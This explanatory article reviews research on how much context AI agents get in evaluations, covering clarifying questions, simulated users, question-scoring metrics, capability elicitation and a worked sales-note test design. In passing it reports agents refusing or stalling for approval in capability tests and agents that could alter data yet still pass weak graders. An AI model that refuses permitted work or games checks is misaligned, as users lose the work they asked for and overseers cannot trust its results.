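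Opus 4.5 solved 78 prompts when it could ask questions, up from 47 when it couldn't, and 28 of the 31 additional prompts were outcome-critical. Asking helped little on benign prompts, where GPT-5.2 fell from 19 solved out of 20 to 17.

Pu and colleagues chose half of these prompts because every trial run on them failed, so the drops in the table don't estimate how much a brief prompt lowers performance in ordinary use. The three scores of 100 also result from choosing tasks that those models could do.

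The gains also need some caution because the agents that could ask questions were warned, "This task may be missing critical information." They might ask less without that hint. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, yet its score for partial progress was 7.0 points higher when the tool was available. Either the warning changed how it worked, or scores can vary that much between runs.

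On MCP-Atlas, models asked at very different rates.

| Model | Runs with a question, out of 300 | Questions in each of those runs | Gain, in points | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 1.73 | 32 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 1.10 | 31 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 1.11 | 32 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 1.06 | 26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 1.05 | 21 | 0.15 |

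Gain per question is the gain divided by the number of questions the model asked. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about 484 questions and Sonnet asked 186. But on SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet rarely asked and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 usually asked and rose from 69% to 91%. Gain per question can also make an agent that asks too little look good. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure in the experiment, 0.24, in the simulated company, where it gained only 4.8 points.

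### Noticing a gap, asking about it and using the answer

An agent benefits from a user only if it notices that something is missing, asks a useful question and acts on the reply. An agent that manages each step 80% of the time succeeds in 0.8³, or 51%, of tasks. One that always asks the right question but uses only half the answers succeeds in 50%. These agents need different improvements but score almost the same.

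Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore tested the steps separately on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o summarize each issue so vaguely that an agent shouldn't be able to solve it from the summary alone.

In the first test, the researchers gave agents either the full issue or the summary and recorded whether the agents asked anything. When told only to ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the summaries and 8% of the full issues. When the instructions stressed that success depended on having all the details, those rates were 82% and 3%. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 91% of the summaries but also on 95% of the full issues, so its questions didn't indicate that it had noticed missing information. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions.

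The second test measured how much the agents learned. Vijayvargiya and colleagues turned the agent's information before and after the conversation into lists of numbers that represent meaning, *Q* and *P*, and calculated

information gained = 1 − cos(*P*, *Q*)

which is 0 if the answers add nothing. Once a special instruction had forced it to ask, Qwen 3 Coder gained 0.179 from an average of 6.02 questions. Sonnet 4 gained almost as much, 0.171, from 4.03. Llama gained only 0.101, partly because it asked about things the user didn't know, such as workarounds for a bug. Given another issue, in which an unnamed method failed, Sonnet 4 asked which method it was and got the name. The measure gives equal weight to all information, so a long but useless answer could also score well.

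In the third test, every agent had to ask questions. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 learned almost the same amount (0.136 and 0.135), yet they solved 39.6% and 26.8% of the issues. Most of that difference must come from what they did with the answers, including their skill at coding. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the distinction between getting information and using it is now more useful than the ranking.

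The first test counts only questions in the agent's first three turns, so an agent that explored the code for longer before asking would look as if it had missed the gap. The Sonnet models tended to explore before asking, which saves the user from questions the code can answer. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, show how much exploration can matter. They hide three to five details in each of 300 coding and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the hidden details when it could inspect the data and 11% when it had only the request. An agent often can't tell that a term like "overall rating" is unclear until it looks at the data and finds, for example, seven rating columns.

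### One lunch order at four levels of clarity

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate phone apps, using requests written at four levels of clarity. Each level leaves more for the agent to work out than the one before.

| Level | Request | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Each step needed to order a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice | Follow the steps |
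| Standard | The same order, without the route through the menus | Plan the steps |
| Incomplete | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app." | Also find out about the drink and the ice |
| Ambiguous | "Order a hamburger meal." | Also find out which meal |

The simulated user answers questions about the order only at the last two levels. At the first two, it tells the agent to decide for itself, because the request already contains everything the agent needs.

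To prevent lucky guesses, Sun and colleagues make sure the user's preference differs from the app's default for any detail the request may omit. For example, if the app preselects Coke, the user wants Coke Zero. An agent that gets an incomplete order right has therefore almost certainly asked. But apps often preselect what most customers want, so an agent that accepts the defaults would do better in ordinary use than in this test.

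AutoGLM, which could not ask questions, completed 65.2% of the detailed tasks and none of the ambiguous ones. Fairy, which could ask, completed 26.2% of the incomplete tasks in its better configuration and did better than agents that were more skilled at operating the apps. When Sun and colleagues reran the incomplete tasks Fairy had solved without letting it ask questions, it failed them all, as we would expect from the rule about defaults. Even when Fairy could ask, it asked too little and recovered an average of only 17.7% of the missing details. Fairy ran partly on GPT-4o, so newer agents may well do better.

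### Why a vague phrase can do more harm than a gap

An agent asks only if it notices a problem, and vague wording can hide one. That is probably why Pu and colleagues saw signs that vague wording hurt Gemini 3 Flash more than deleting the details did. It solved 29.6% of the prompts from the simulated company when they deleted the details, 27.5% when they substituted generic phrases such as "appropriate format", and 19.2% when they used vague references such as "the file".

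One original prompt asks for sky-blue header cells, with an exact color code, and for centered values. Deletion turned the second instruction into "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is odd enough to make a careful reader stop. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", and an agent can pick one and continue.

Li and colleagues also found that vague wording did more harm than missing information, but their evidence is weak. GPT-4o solved 89.02% of their programming problems after clarification. Without clarification, it solved 10.37% when the prompt lacked technical details, 9.76% when the prompt lacked the goal and 6.71% when the prompt contained a vague term. The last three percentages match 17, 16 and 11 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, the coding test they adapted, so the order could be chance. AM-Bench found the reverse, so vague wording is probably worse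 only when the sentence still looks complete enough to act on.

### What a question costs

A question interrupts the user and can stop the work until a reply arrives. Let *p* be the agent's chance of guessing correctly, *L* the loss if it guesses wrong, and *c* the cost of a question. If the reply would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a note with the wrong growth figure would waste an hour of the manager's time, and answering a question takes five minutes. The agent should ask unless it is at least 92% sure. If a mistake would delete a live database, *L* is so large that the agent should ask even when it is almost certain.

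To test whether agents respond to *c*, Pu and colleagues described the user's availability to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured the gain in partial credit on MCP-Atlas over runs in which the model couldn't ask questions.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive, to be interrupted only if necessary | 124 | 16.7 |
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Doing other work, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
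| Supervisor, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Sonnet asked the user without a description 62 more questions than it asked the busy executive, and it scored 6.6 points higher. Over 300 runs, that is the equivalent of about 20 more complete tasks, or one for every three extra questions. It asked the supervisor another 80 questions and gained another 2.3 points, or about one task for every twelve extra questions. The 2.3-point gain may be chance, but the additional 80 questions clearly helped less. An evaluator who wants to predict how an agent will behave in a particular firm should describe the users it will actually have.

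### Simulated users are easier to work with than people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer service tasks. The agent was the same in both cases. The simulated customers gave complete information early, showed less uncertainty than people and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

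Zhou and colleagues also rated how closely each simulator resembled people, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic users. The gap with real customers may be wider, because the human participants were role-playing from written instructions and had no problem of their own to solve. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise found that simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions.

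A user who reveals too much also makes it harder to tell agents apart. If "Can you tell me more?" produces every missing detail, a vague question gets as much information as a precise one. *HiL-Bench* avoids this with a model that compares each question with a list of hidden details. If one matches, the model returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". This can be too strict, since a sensible question about a detail the task's author forgot to list gets the same reply as a pointless one. Evaluators can check for both problems by reading some conversations and repeating a sample of tasks with people.

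### Scoring questions without rewarding spam or guesswork

Counting how quickly an agent gets its answers isn't enough. In *ClarEval*, CodeLlama-70B needed an average of 1.60 turns to obtain a missing detail and Claude Opus 4.1 needed 1.90. But the average covers only the details that an agent did obtain, which were 38.5% for CodeLlama and 93.0% for Opus. Li and colleagues therefore combine coverage and speed:

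efficiency-adjusted recall = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ 1 ÷ log₂(*t* + 1)

*N* is the number of missing details, and the sum covers the details the agent obtained, where *t* is the turn in which it obtained each one. A detail obtained in the first turn is worth 1, in the second 0.63 and in the third 0.5. If two details are missing, an agent that gets both in the first turn scores 1, and an agent that gets one in the first turn and the other in the second scores about 0.82. An agent that gets only one detail, in the first turn, scores 0.5. Opus is well ahead by this measure, at about 0.61 to 0.28.

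The formula counts turns, so a first message with twenty questions could still score 1. Pu and colleagues, by contrast, treat bundled questions as a fault, the most common one they found. Whether one long message is better than several short ones depends on the user, who may prefer a single interruption or may overlook half of a long list.

Trinh and colleagues penalize unnecessary questions directly. Precision is the share of questions that concern a hidden detail, and recall is the share of hidden details that the agent asks about. Their score is

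Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task hides five details:

| Agent's behavior | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks 50 questions, 4 of them relevant | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| Asks 1 relevant question | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Asks 4 questions, all relevant | 100% | 80% | 88.9% |

An agent that asks nothing gets none of the missing details and earns no credit. The best Ask-F1 in *HiL-Bench* was 57.5%, for Opus 4.6 on database tasks. Its success rate on those tasks fell from 90.7% with full information to 39.3% when it had to ask, partly because it needed every detail to succeed. If a task is missing four details and the agent asks about each with probability 0.61, it will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. Trinh and colleagues allowed three attempts, which makes at least one success more likely.

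Ask-F1 can't reward an agent for staying silent when the prompt is complete, because there are no hidden details to recall. The evaluator can cover that case by mixing in complete prompts, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did, and reporting how often the agent asks questions on them.

Another approach is to subtract a stated price for each question from the agent's success. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 solved 74 of the 100 prompts with a user available, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 71. Over three attempts, they asked about 4.84 and 1.86 questions per prompt. Their net scores are equal when

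74 − 4.84*c* = 71 − 1.86*c*

which gives *c* ≈ 1. If a question costs more than about 1% of the value of a solved prompt, Sonnet comes out ahead. Publishing success and questions separately lets each buyer choose a price.

Agents also ask questions for different purposes. *DelegationBench* (2026) distinguishes acting, asking for permission, asking for missing information and refusing. A plain "yes" settled simple requests for permission 97.5% of the time, but was much less reliable when a question asked for both permission and missing information. For example, "yes" is enough to answer "May I delete the old branch?" if there is only one old branch, but if there are three, it doesn't specify which one to delete.

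All of these scores still reward a lucky guess to some extent, because a correct guess completes the task. The evaluator can reduce that reward by using families of tasks that differ only in the hidden answer, like those of Huang, Zhang and colleagues, and giving credit only to an agent that passes every task in the family. In the manager example, the two possible wishes make a family of two tasks. An agent that always reports the same figure gets no credit, and one that picks at random gets credit only a quarter of the time.

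## How much context should a given evaluation supply?

The right amount of context depends on what someone will conclude from the score. A safety team that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to measure the most it can do, and a one-line prompt may not bring out an ability that a persistent attacker would find. A firm choosing an agent needs to know how it will handle the requests its staff actually write. If those are one-line messages, the agent's score on a long, careful prompt is a poor guide. The two evaluations can therefore rarely use the same prompt.

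### Finding the most a model can do

Capability elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance, for example by improving its prompt, tools or training. METR's 2024 guidelines explain that tests for dangerous capabilities need it because users may try many ways of getting a widely available model to do something harmful, and anyone who steals the model can also retrain it. A model's failure after a short, vague prompt is weak evidence about what those people could get it to do.

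The prompt for such a test should therefore include whatever a determined user would supply, such as a clear goal and advice on using the tools. Supplying more can overstate the danger. If a tester wants to know whether a model could help a novice carry out an attack but puts an expert's plan in the prompt, a pass shows that the model can follow a plan the novice wouldn't have had. A team of professional hackers might have such a plan, so a test for that threat could include it.

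METR recommends that evaluators improve the agent on a development set of tasks, then measure it on a separate test set, so that they don't tailor the improvements to the test tasks. It also recommends sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them. If the agent refuses, or submits unchecked work with plenty of its budget left, evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If it misunderstands a difficult technical concept, they try to help on the development set but still count any failure on the test set.

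One easily fixed failure is waiting for approval or more information. Waiting might be an agent's best response to an unclear request at work, but nobody will reply in a capability test, so waiting there only hides what the model can do.

METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". For their 2025 measurements of time horizons, Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of engineering time on each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. They wrote no task-specific prompts for the longer sets. They regard the results as a reasonable lower bound, because elicitation can make a very large difference.

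### Advice on how to work, and hints about the answer

METR's guidelines separate general help from hints by asking whether the same text could go in the prompt for every task. General help includes the current date and an explanation of the tools. A fact that matters to only one task is a hint, and the guidelines normally count an agent's failure to know it as a real limitation. They make an exception for faulty tasks, such as one whose instructions have two reasonable readings but whose grader accepts only one.

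GDPval shows how much difference general advice can make. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a page of instructions that apply to almost any office document. It had to avoid unusual characters, create PDFs with a particular program, turn every page or slide into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and then compare its files with the request. The instructions didn't help with the substance of a task, such as choosing a tax rule or finding a figure.

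Agents inspected images of their work in 97% of cases, up from 15%. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, alongside the 5-point gain in experts' preferences. GPT-5 could evidently check its work more than it did by default, but checking didn't always fix the errors, since most slide decks still had serious ones. Patwardhan and colleagues also improved the harness and had a model pick the best of four attempts, so the instructions may not account for the whole gain in preference.

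General advice can make a larger difference on tasks where an agent improves its work over many attempts. In a 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's taste by writing instructions for poems and seeing how the judge scored the results. A general prompt and a changed harness together roughly doubled its performance. After each submission, the harness passed the work to a fresh agent with the files and a summary. The prompt suggested ways to experiment, such as comparing high-scoring and low-scoring examples, and said that nearly perfect scores were possible.

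That last piece of information seems to have mattered a great deal. By itself, it raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the same kind of task, while a long instruction to try hard didn't help. A sentence giving this information would pass the test of fitting every task in the set, and it is reasonable to include when estimating what the model can do. But someone with a real problem often doesn't know how good the best solution is, so a prediction of performance at work should leave the sentence out unless users would know it too.

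Whether advice counts as a hint also depends on the other tasks in the test. "Check that every figure uses the same unit" is sensible advice for any job with spreadsheets. But if half the test spreadsheets have a unit error and very few real ones do, the advice reveals what is being tested. Evaluators can reduce this problem by writing the advice before they see the test tasks. They can also include spreadsheets without errors to catch agents that "correct" good data because the prompt primed them to find mistakes.

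### Predicting usefulness at work

To predict how useful an agent will be, an evaluator should copy the briefing that its users will give. The best guide is a sample of their own requests, because people in different jobs leave out different things. If their requests vary, the evaluator can test each kind and weight the results. Suppose 70% of a firm's requests are brief, and an agent completes 50% of jobs with brief prompts and 80% with full ones. Its expected success rate is

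0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%

This assumes the jobs are equally hard. If staff write more when a job is hard, the evaluator needs to keep each request with the job it came from.

The test should also include any background that the firm will give every agent automatically, such as a style guide or instructions like GDPval's. Leaving it out would make the agent look worse than it will perform in use.

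Well-specified tasks may make an agent look more capable than it is, even if the prompts are brief. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including whether the grader applies constraints that the instructions don't fully explain and whether the agent has to seek out information. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and none had more than 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

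Each additional kind of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points, compared with what the task's length would predict. This is a firm reason to doubt that a score from tidy tasks will carry over to messy ones. But the figure doesn't measure the effect of missing context, because the researchers chose features they expected to cause models trouble, and many of these, such as competing with other agents, have nothing to do with the prompt.

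### Comparing agents with people

In a fair comparison, the person and the agent get the same briefing, tools and chance to ask questions. METR's guidelines count it as a fault in the task if people, even unknowingly, used information the agent could not access.

The length of the briefing can also affect the comparison. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Adding background to a short task could therefore increase the time a person needs without making the work harder, and an agent that completed it would appear to have done a longer task.

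An evaluation that compares an agent with a firm's insiders needs to give the agent the same background the insiders have. If the agent can't get the parts the firm never wrote down, the evaluator should report the result as a comparison between an insider and a newcomer.

### Can a prompt say too much?

A prompt can reveal part of what the agent is supposed to work out, but extra words might also distract or mislead it. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tested whether models do better with more information. The models sorted short messages from economics experiments, using codebooks that researchers had written for human annotators.

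One task was to decide whether a message contained a promise. The other two were to rate how many steps ahead a message's writer was reasoning about other players. For the two rating tasks, the researchers independently varied the instructions (full or one line), the background on the game (four amounts) and the theory behind the ratings (four amounts), which produced 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 prompts per task. The promise task has no theory, so it had 2 × 4 = 8 prompts. The researchers tested worked examples separately, by adding them to the barest prompt and to the full codebook.

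The table shows how often GPT-5.4 agreed with the label that two human annotators had both chosen.

| Task | One-line prompt | Full codebook | One-line prompt with examples | Full codebook with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73% | 74% | 90% | 88% |
| Strategic thinking, voting game | 47% | 81% | 85% | 84% |
| Strategic thinking, coordination games | 50% | 81% | 70% | 82% |

The model's existing notion of a promise was roughly right, so the codebook's definitions added almost nothing. It needed much more explanation of the technical scale for strategic thinking. The value of some information also depended on what else the prompt included. In the voting game with one-line instructions, background on the game helped little or did harm on its own, but it became useful once the prompt included the theory. An evaluator who adds one detail at a time could wrongly conclude that such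 background is useless.

More thinking did not reliably make up for the missing information. With the one-line prompt, a high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4's agreement by 19.7 points in the coordination games but lowered it by 11.5 points in the voting game. With the full codebook, the high setting made no significant difference.

Çelebi and Penczynski made the codebook 50% to 275% longer, first with relevant explanation and then with the same amount of irrelevant text. Neither addition significantly changed GPT-5.4's results. Extra text was more likely to worsen the results of smaller models. In the voting game, those models did best with detailed instructions and little or no background.

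These results only partly apply to agents. A model that labels a message gives one answer and has no files to search for a missing definition. An agent might find the definition itself, so a brief prompt could hurt its performance less. But an agent also follows the prompt over many steps, and an irrelevant instruction could send it to the wrong folder and affect everything it does next. The experiment is good evidence that a strong model can ignore surplus text in a short task, but weaker evidence that it can do so in a job that lasts for hours.

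An agent can have more trouble with a detail that looks helpful but is slightly wrong. Kwa and colleagues had a task in which the agent searched a set of folders to answer a question that began "According to the AR report". They made a harder version by replacing the folder names with random numbers and giving the files meaningless names like "final". They also removed the mention of the AR report from the prompt and instead told the agent to look in one of the resources in a particular folder.

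| Version | o1's success rate | Time people took |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 24 minutes |
| Scrambled names and new prompt | 50% | 53 minutes |

If scrambling the names helped o1, it was probably by removing a misleading one. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. With the names scrambled, it searched more broadly. People took more than twice as long with the scrambled names, presumably because they had been using the original ones to find their way around.

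The researchers made only about a hundred runs across the two versions. If they split the runs evenly, a gap of 16 points or more would appear by chance about one time in ten. The case is still a useful warning for comparing models with people, since one change to a task made it slower for people and apparently easier for o1. Evaluators can catch errors like this by checking every name in the prompt against the files and reading a few failed runs before blaming the model.

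### Recording what the agent was told

Readers can't interpret a score without knowing what context the evaluator supplied. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page record with four fields. A completed record for the sales note might read as follows.

| Field | What it records | Entry for the sales note |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work the test stands for | Analysis of company records |
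| Tested setting | Materials, tools, role, and where in the work the test begins | An analyst with a folder and a spreadsheet program, starting when the request arrives |
| Required work product | What the next person needs | A note the board can use, with a growth figure that someone can check |
| Evaluated result | What the grader checks | The figure, its source, the length of the note, and whether the files are unchanged |

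The "tested setting" field separates materials the evaluator supplies from sources the prompt only names. In one GDPval task, the agent has to create a tool for assessing the risk of giving someone a federal grant. The prompt names the relevant regulations but doesn't attach them, so the agent has to know them or find them. The field also covers choices the evaluator has already made for the agent, such as which documents are relevant. An agent given a folder with only the five relevant documents has a different job from one given an archive of five thousand, even if the request is the same.

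Comparing the last two fields reveals requirements that the grader doesn't check. If the task or the benchmark's own claims include such a requirement, Hua and colleagues call the omission an evaluation gap. If the requirement only follows from how the work would continue in practice, such as someone signing off the grant tool, they call the omission a scope boundary. The score is then still valid but doesn't cover that later work.

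Hua and colleagues' clearest example of an evaluation gap comes from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In one task, the agent must write a script that uploads a file of users to a storage service. They wrote three wrong versions of the script, including one that uploads only the first row and one that scrambles every email address. All three passed the benchmark's six tests. Adding one check that compared the uploaded rows with the original file caught all three. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, an agent could alter data that it should have preserved and still pass.

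A full prompt doesn't help much if the grader ignores many of its details. If an agent scores the same with full and brief prompts, an evaluator might conclude that the agent worked out the details missing from the brief one, even though the grader never checked them.

Filling in the record still takes judgment. When a second author completed the four fields for three example tasks, 7 of the 12 entries fully matched the originals and the other 5 partly matched. After the team clarified the definitions, 10 of a third author's entries fully matched. All the coders helped write the paper, so outsiders might agree less.

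### Recovering the context of a real request

An evaluator who wants realistic context can start from work that people have already given to agents. The evaluator also needs the user's files, because a request like "fix the login page" means little without them. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) reconstruct those files from records of coding sessions. They collected 20,000 anonymized records from users who had agreed to research use, and turned 129 of the records into tasks.

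A record shows only what the original agent read or changed. Models therefore restore the files that appear in it, undo the changes made during the session, and fill gaps by inference or from public sources. They also rebuild the software environment. To check the result, they repeat the original agent's actions in the rebuilt setting and compare each response with the one in the record. A model scores each match from 0 to 1, and the replay score is the average:

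replay score = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ) ÷ *n*

where *m* is the score for one action and *n* is the number of actions scored. Low scores show the models what to repair before they try again.

The mean replay score was 0.9175, and the acceptance rate for recovered workspaces was 82.6%. Shi and colleagues report that some tasks still lack core files after people have checked them. Even a high replay score covers only the places where the first agent looked. A more thorough agent might look for a file that the first one ignored, find it missing or invented, and do worse as a result. The tasks also lack anything the user knew but never typed, unless it came up later in the session.

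The method is still a good way to learn how much context users supply, because nobody has to imagine a typical request. It needs detailed records, which many offices don't have. Those offices could save the request and a copy of the folder whenever someone delegates a task, before any work begins.

### A full and a brief run of the sales note

The evaluator can now design a test of the sales note. Suppose the aim is to predict how an agent will handle this manager's usual short requests. The folder contains the draft and audited spreadsheets, a table of exchange rates and the previous year's note. The brief prompt is:

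> Write me a note on last year's sales growth. The figures are in the folder. Do not change the spreadsheets or email anyone.

The evaluator lists every detail the grader will check and notes whether it is stated in the prompt, found in the folder, standard in the profession, or available from the manager on request.

| Detail | Mark in the brief run | Where the agent can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Report last year's sales growth | Stated | The prompt |
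| Leave the spreadsheets alone and email nobody | Stated | The prompt |
| Use the audited figures | Discoverable | The file names |
| Count the year from July to June | Discoverable | The previous note |
| Convert the March figure from thousands | Discoverable | A comparison with the other months |
| Write one page and round growth to one decimal place | Discoverable | The previous note |
| Mention that the draft gives a different figure | Conventional | Professional practice |
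| Include or remove exchange-rate effects | On request | The manager |

A detail that fits none of the four marks is a hidden requirement. The evaluator also needs to check the marks against the folder. If the previous note says it removes exchange-rate effects, the last detail becomes discoverable, and an agent that doesn't ask about it may already have read the note.

In the full run, every mark becomes "stated":

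> Write a one-page note on how much sales grew last year, from July to June. Use the audited spreadsheet, and mention that the draft gives a different figure. The March figure is in thousands, so convert it. Remove exchange-rate effects. Round growth to one decimal place. Do not change the spreadsheets or email anyone.

Everything else stays the same, including the folder, harness, time limit and grader. A simulated manager is available in both runs and reveals the exchange-rate preference only if the agent asks. Keeping the manager in the full run shows whether the agent asks unnecessary questions. The evaluator also needs many versions of the task, with different companies and figures. The manager should want exchange-rate effects removed in only half of them, so that no fixed habit always works. Only some of the spreadsheets should contain a unit error.

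Suppose an agent passes 36 of 40 versions with the full prompt and 20 with the brief one. The grader's results for each detail show whether the agent mostly chose the wrong file, missed the unit error or failed to ask the manager. A third run can test whether general advice would help by keeping the brief prompt and having the harness add standing instructions to compare all the sources, check the units and ask about any choice that would change the result.

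If the agent now passes 28, the instructions have recovered 8 of the 16 lost passes. If those eight tasks all changed from fail to pass and none changed the other way, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. The firm could then install the instructions for everyone without asking the manager to change habits. If the score stays at 20, the manager may have to write longer requests, or the firm may need a different agent.

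To estimate the most the model can do, the evaluator would start from the full prompt and add the standing instructions and better tools. To compare the agent with analysts, they would give both the same folder, request and access to the manager. The full and brief versions would then need different analysts, because someone who had read in the full version that the March figures are in thousands would still know it when trying the brief one.
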